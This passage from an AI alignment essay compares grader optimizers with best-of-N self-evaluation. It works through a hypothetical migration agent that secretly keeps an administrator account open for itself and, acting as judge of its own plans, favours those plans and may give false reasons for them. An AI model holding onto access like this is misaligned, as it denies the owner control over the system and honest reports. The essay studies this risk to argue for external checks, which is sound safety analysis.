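Turner and Shah never settled which agents count as grader optimizers. Turner had sketched a program for an agent that cares about diamonds. The agent samples five changes to its current plan, predicts the results, and adopts a change if it would lead to more diamonds. Shah said that this looked like an ordinary grader optimizer. Turner answered that a grader optimizer would rank plans by the predicted output of its diamond evaluator, not by the predicted number of diamonds. Shah replied that in either case the agent chooses plans using the output of some predictive model.

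Turner's program is close to best-of-N self-evaluation, except that it selects among small changes instead of whole plans. So if the two kinds of agent really do differ, the difference is in what the planner and judge are aiming at, and both kinds can use the same selection procedure.

### A model with the wrong aim

Self-evaluation offers the least protection when the model has a wrong aim. Suppose a model has come to value keeping its own access to the systems it works on, and 20% of its migration plans leave an administrator account open for the agent, which the owner doesn't want. When the same model judges the plans, it prefers the ones that leave the account open.

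| Judge, choosing among four plans | Chance that the chosen plan keeps the account open |
|---|---|
| Doesn't notice or care about the account | 20% |
| Has the same aim as the planner | 59% |
| Shares the owner's wishes and notices the account | 0.2% |

Letting the model choose among its own plans nearly triples the chance of the outcome the owner wants to avoid. This can happen even if the judge assesses every plan accurately, because it may rank them by its own aim rather than the owner's. A more capable judge would then choose bad plans more reliably.

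Adding a sentence about the two date formats to the prompt can correct the shared mistake, because a model trying to make the migration work will use the information. But a model with the wrong aim can have all the information the owner has and still choose the plan that keeps the account open. Asking it to explain its choice may not help either, because it can give other reasons for preferring the plan.

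A fresh context removes the bias that comes from seeing a plan in the model's own turn, but the model still has the same aim. Repeated votes would mostly repeat its preference. The aim might not show up equally in every prompt, so a judge told to look for leftover accounts could still reject some of these plans, but only if the owner had thought of the danger and the model followed the instruction honestly. A program that lists the open accounts after a trial migration doesn't depend on the model's aims or honesty, though someone still has to think of running it.
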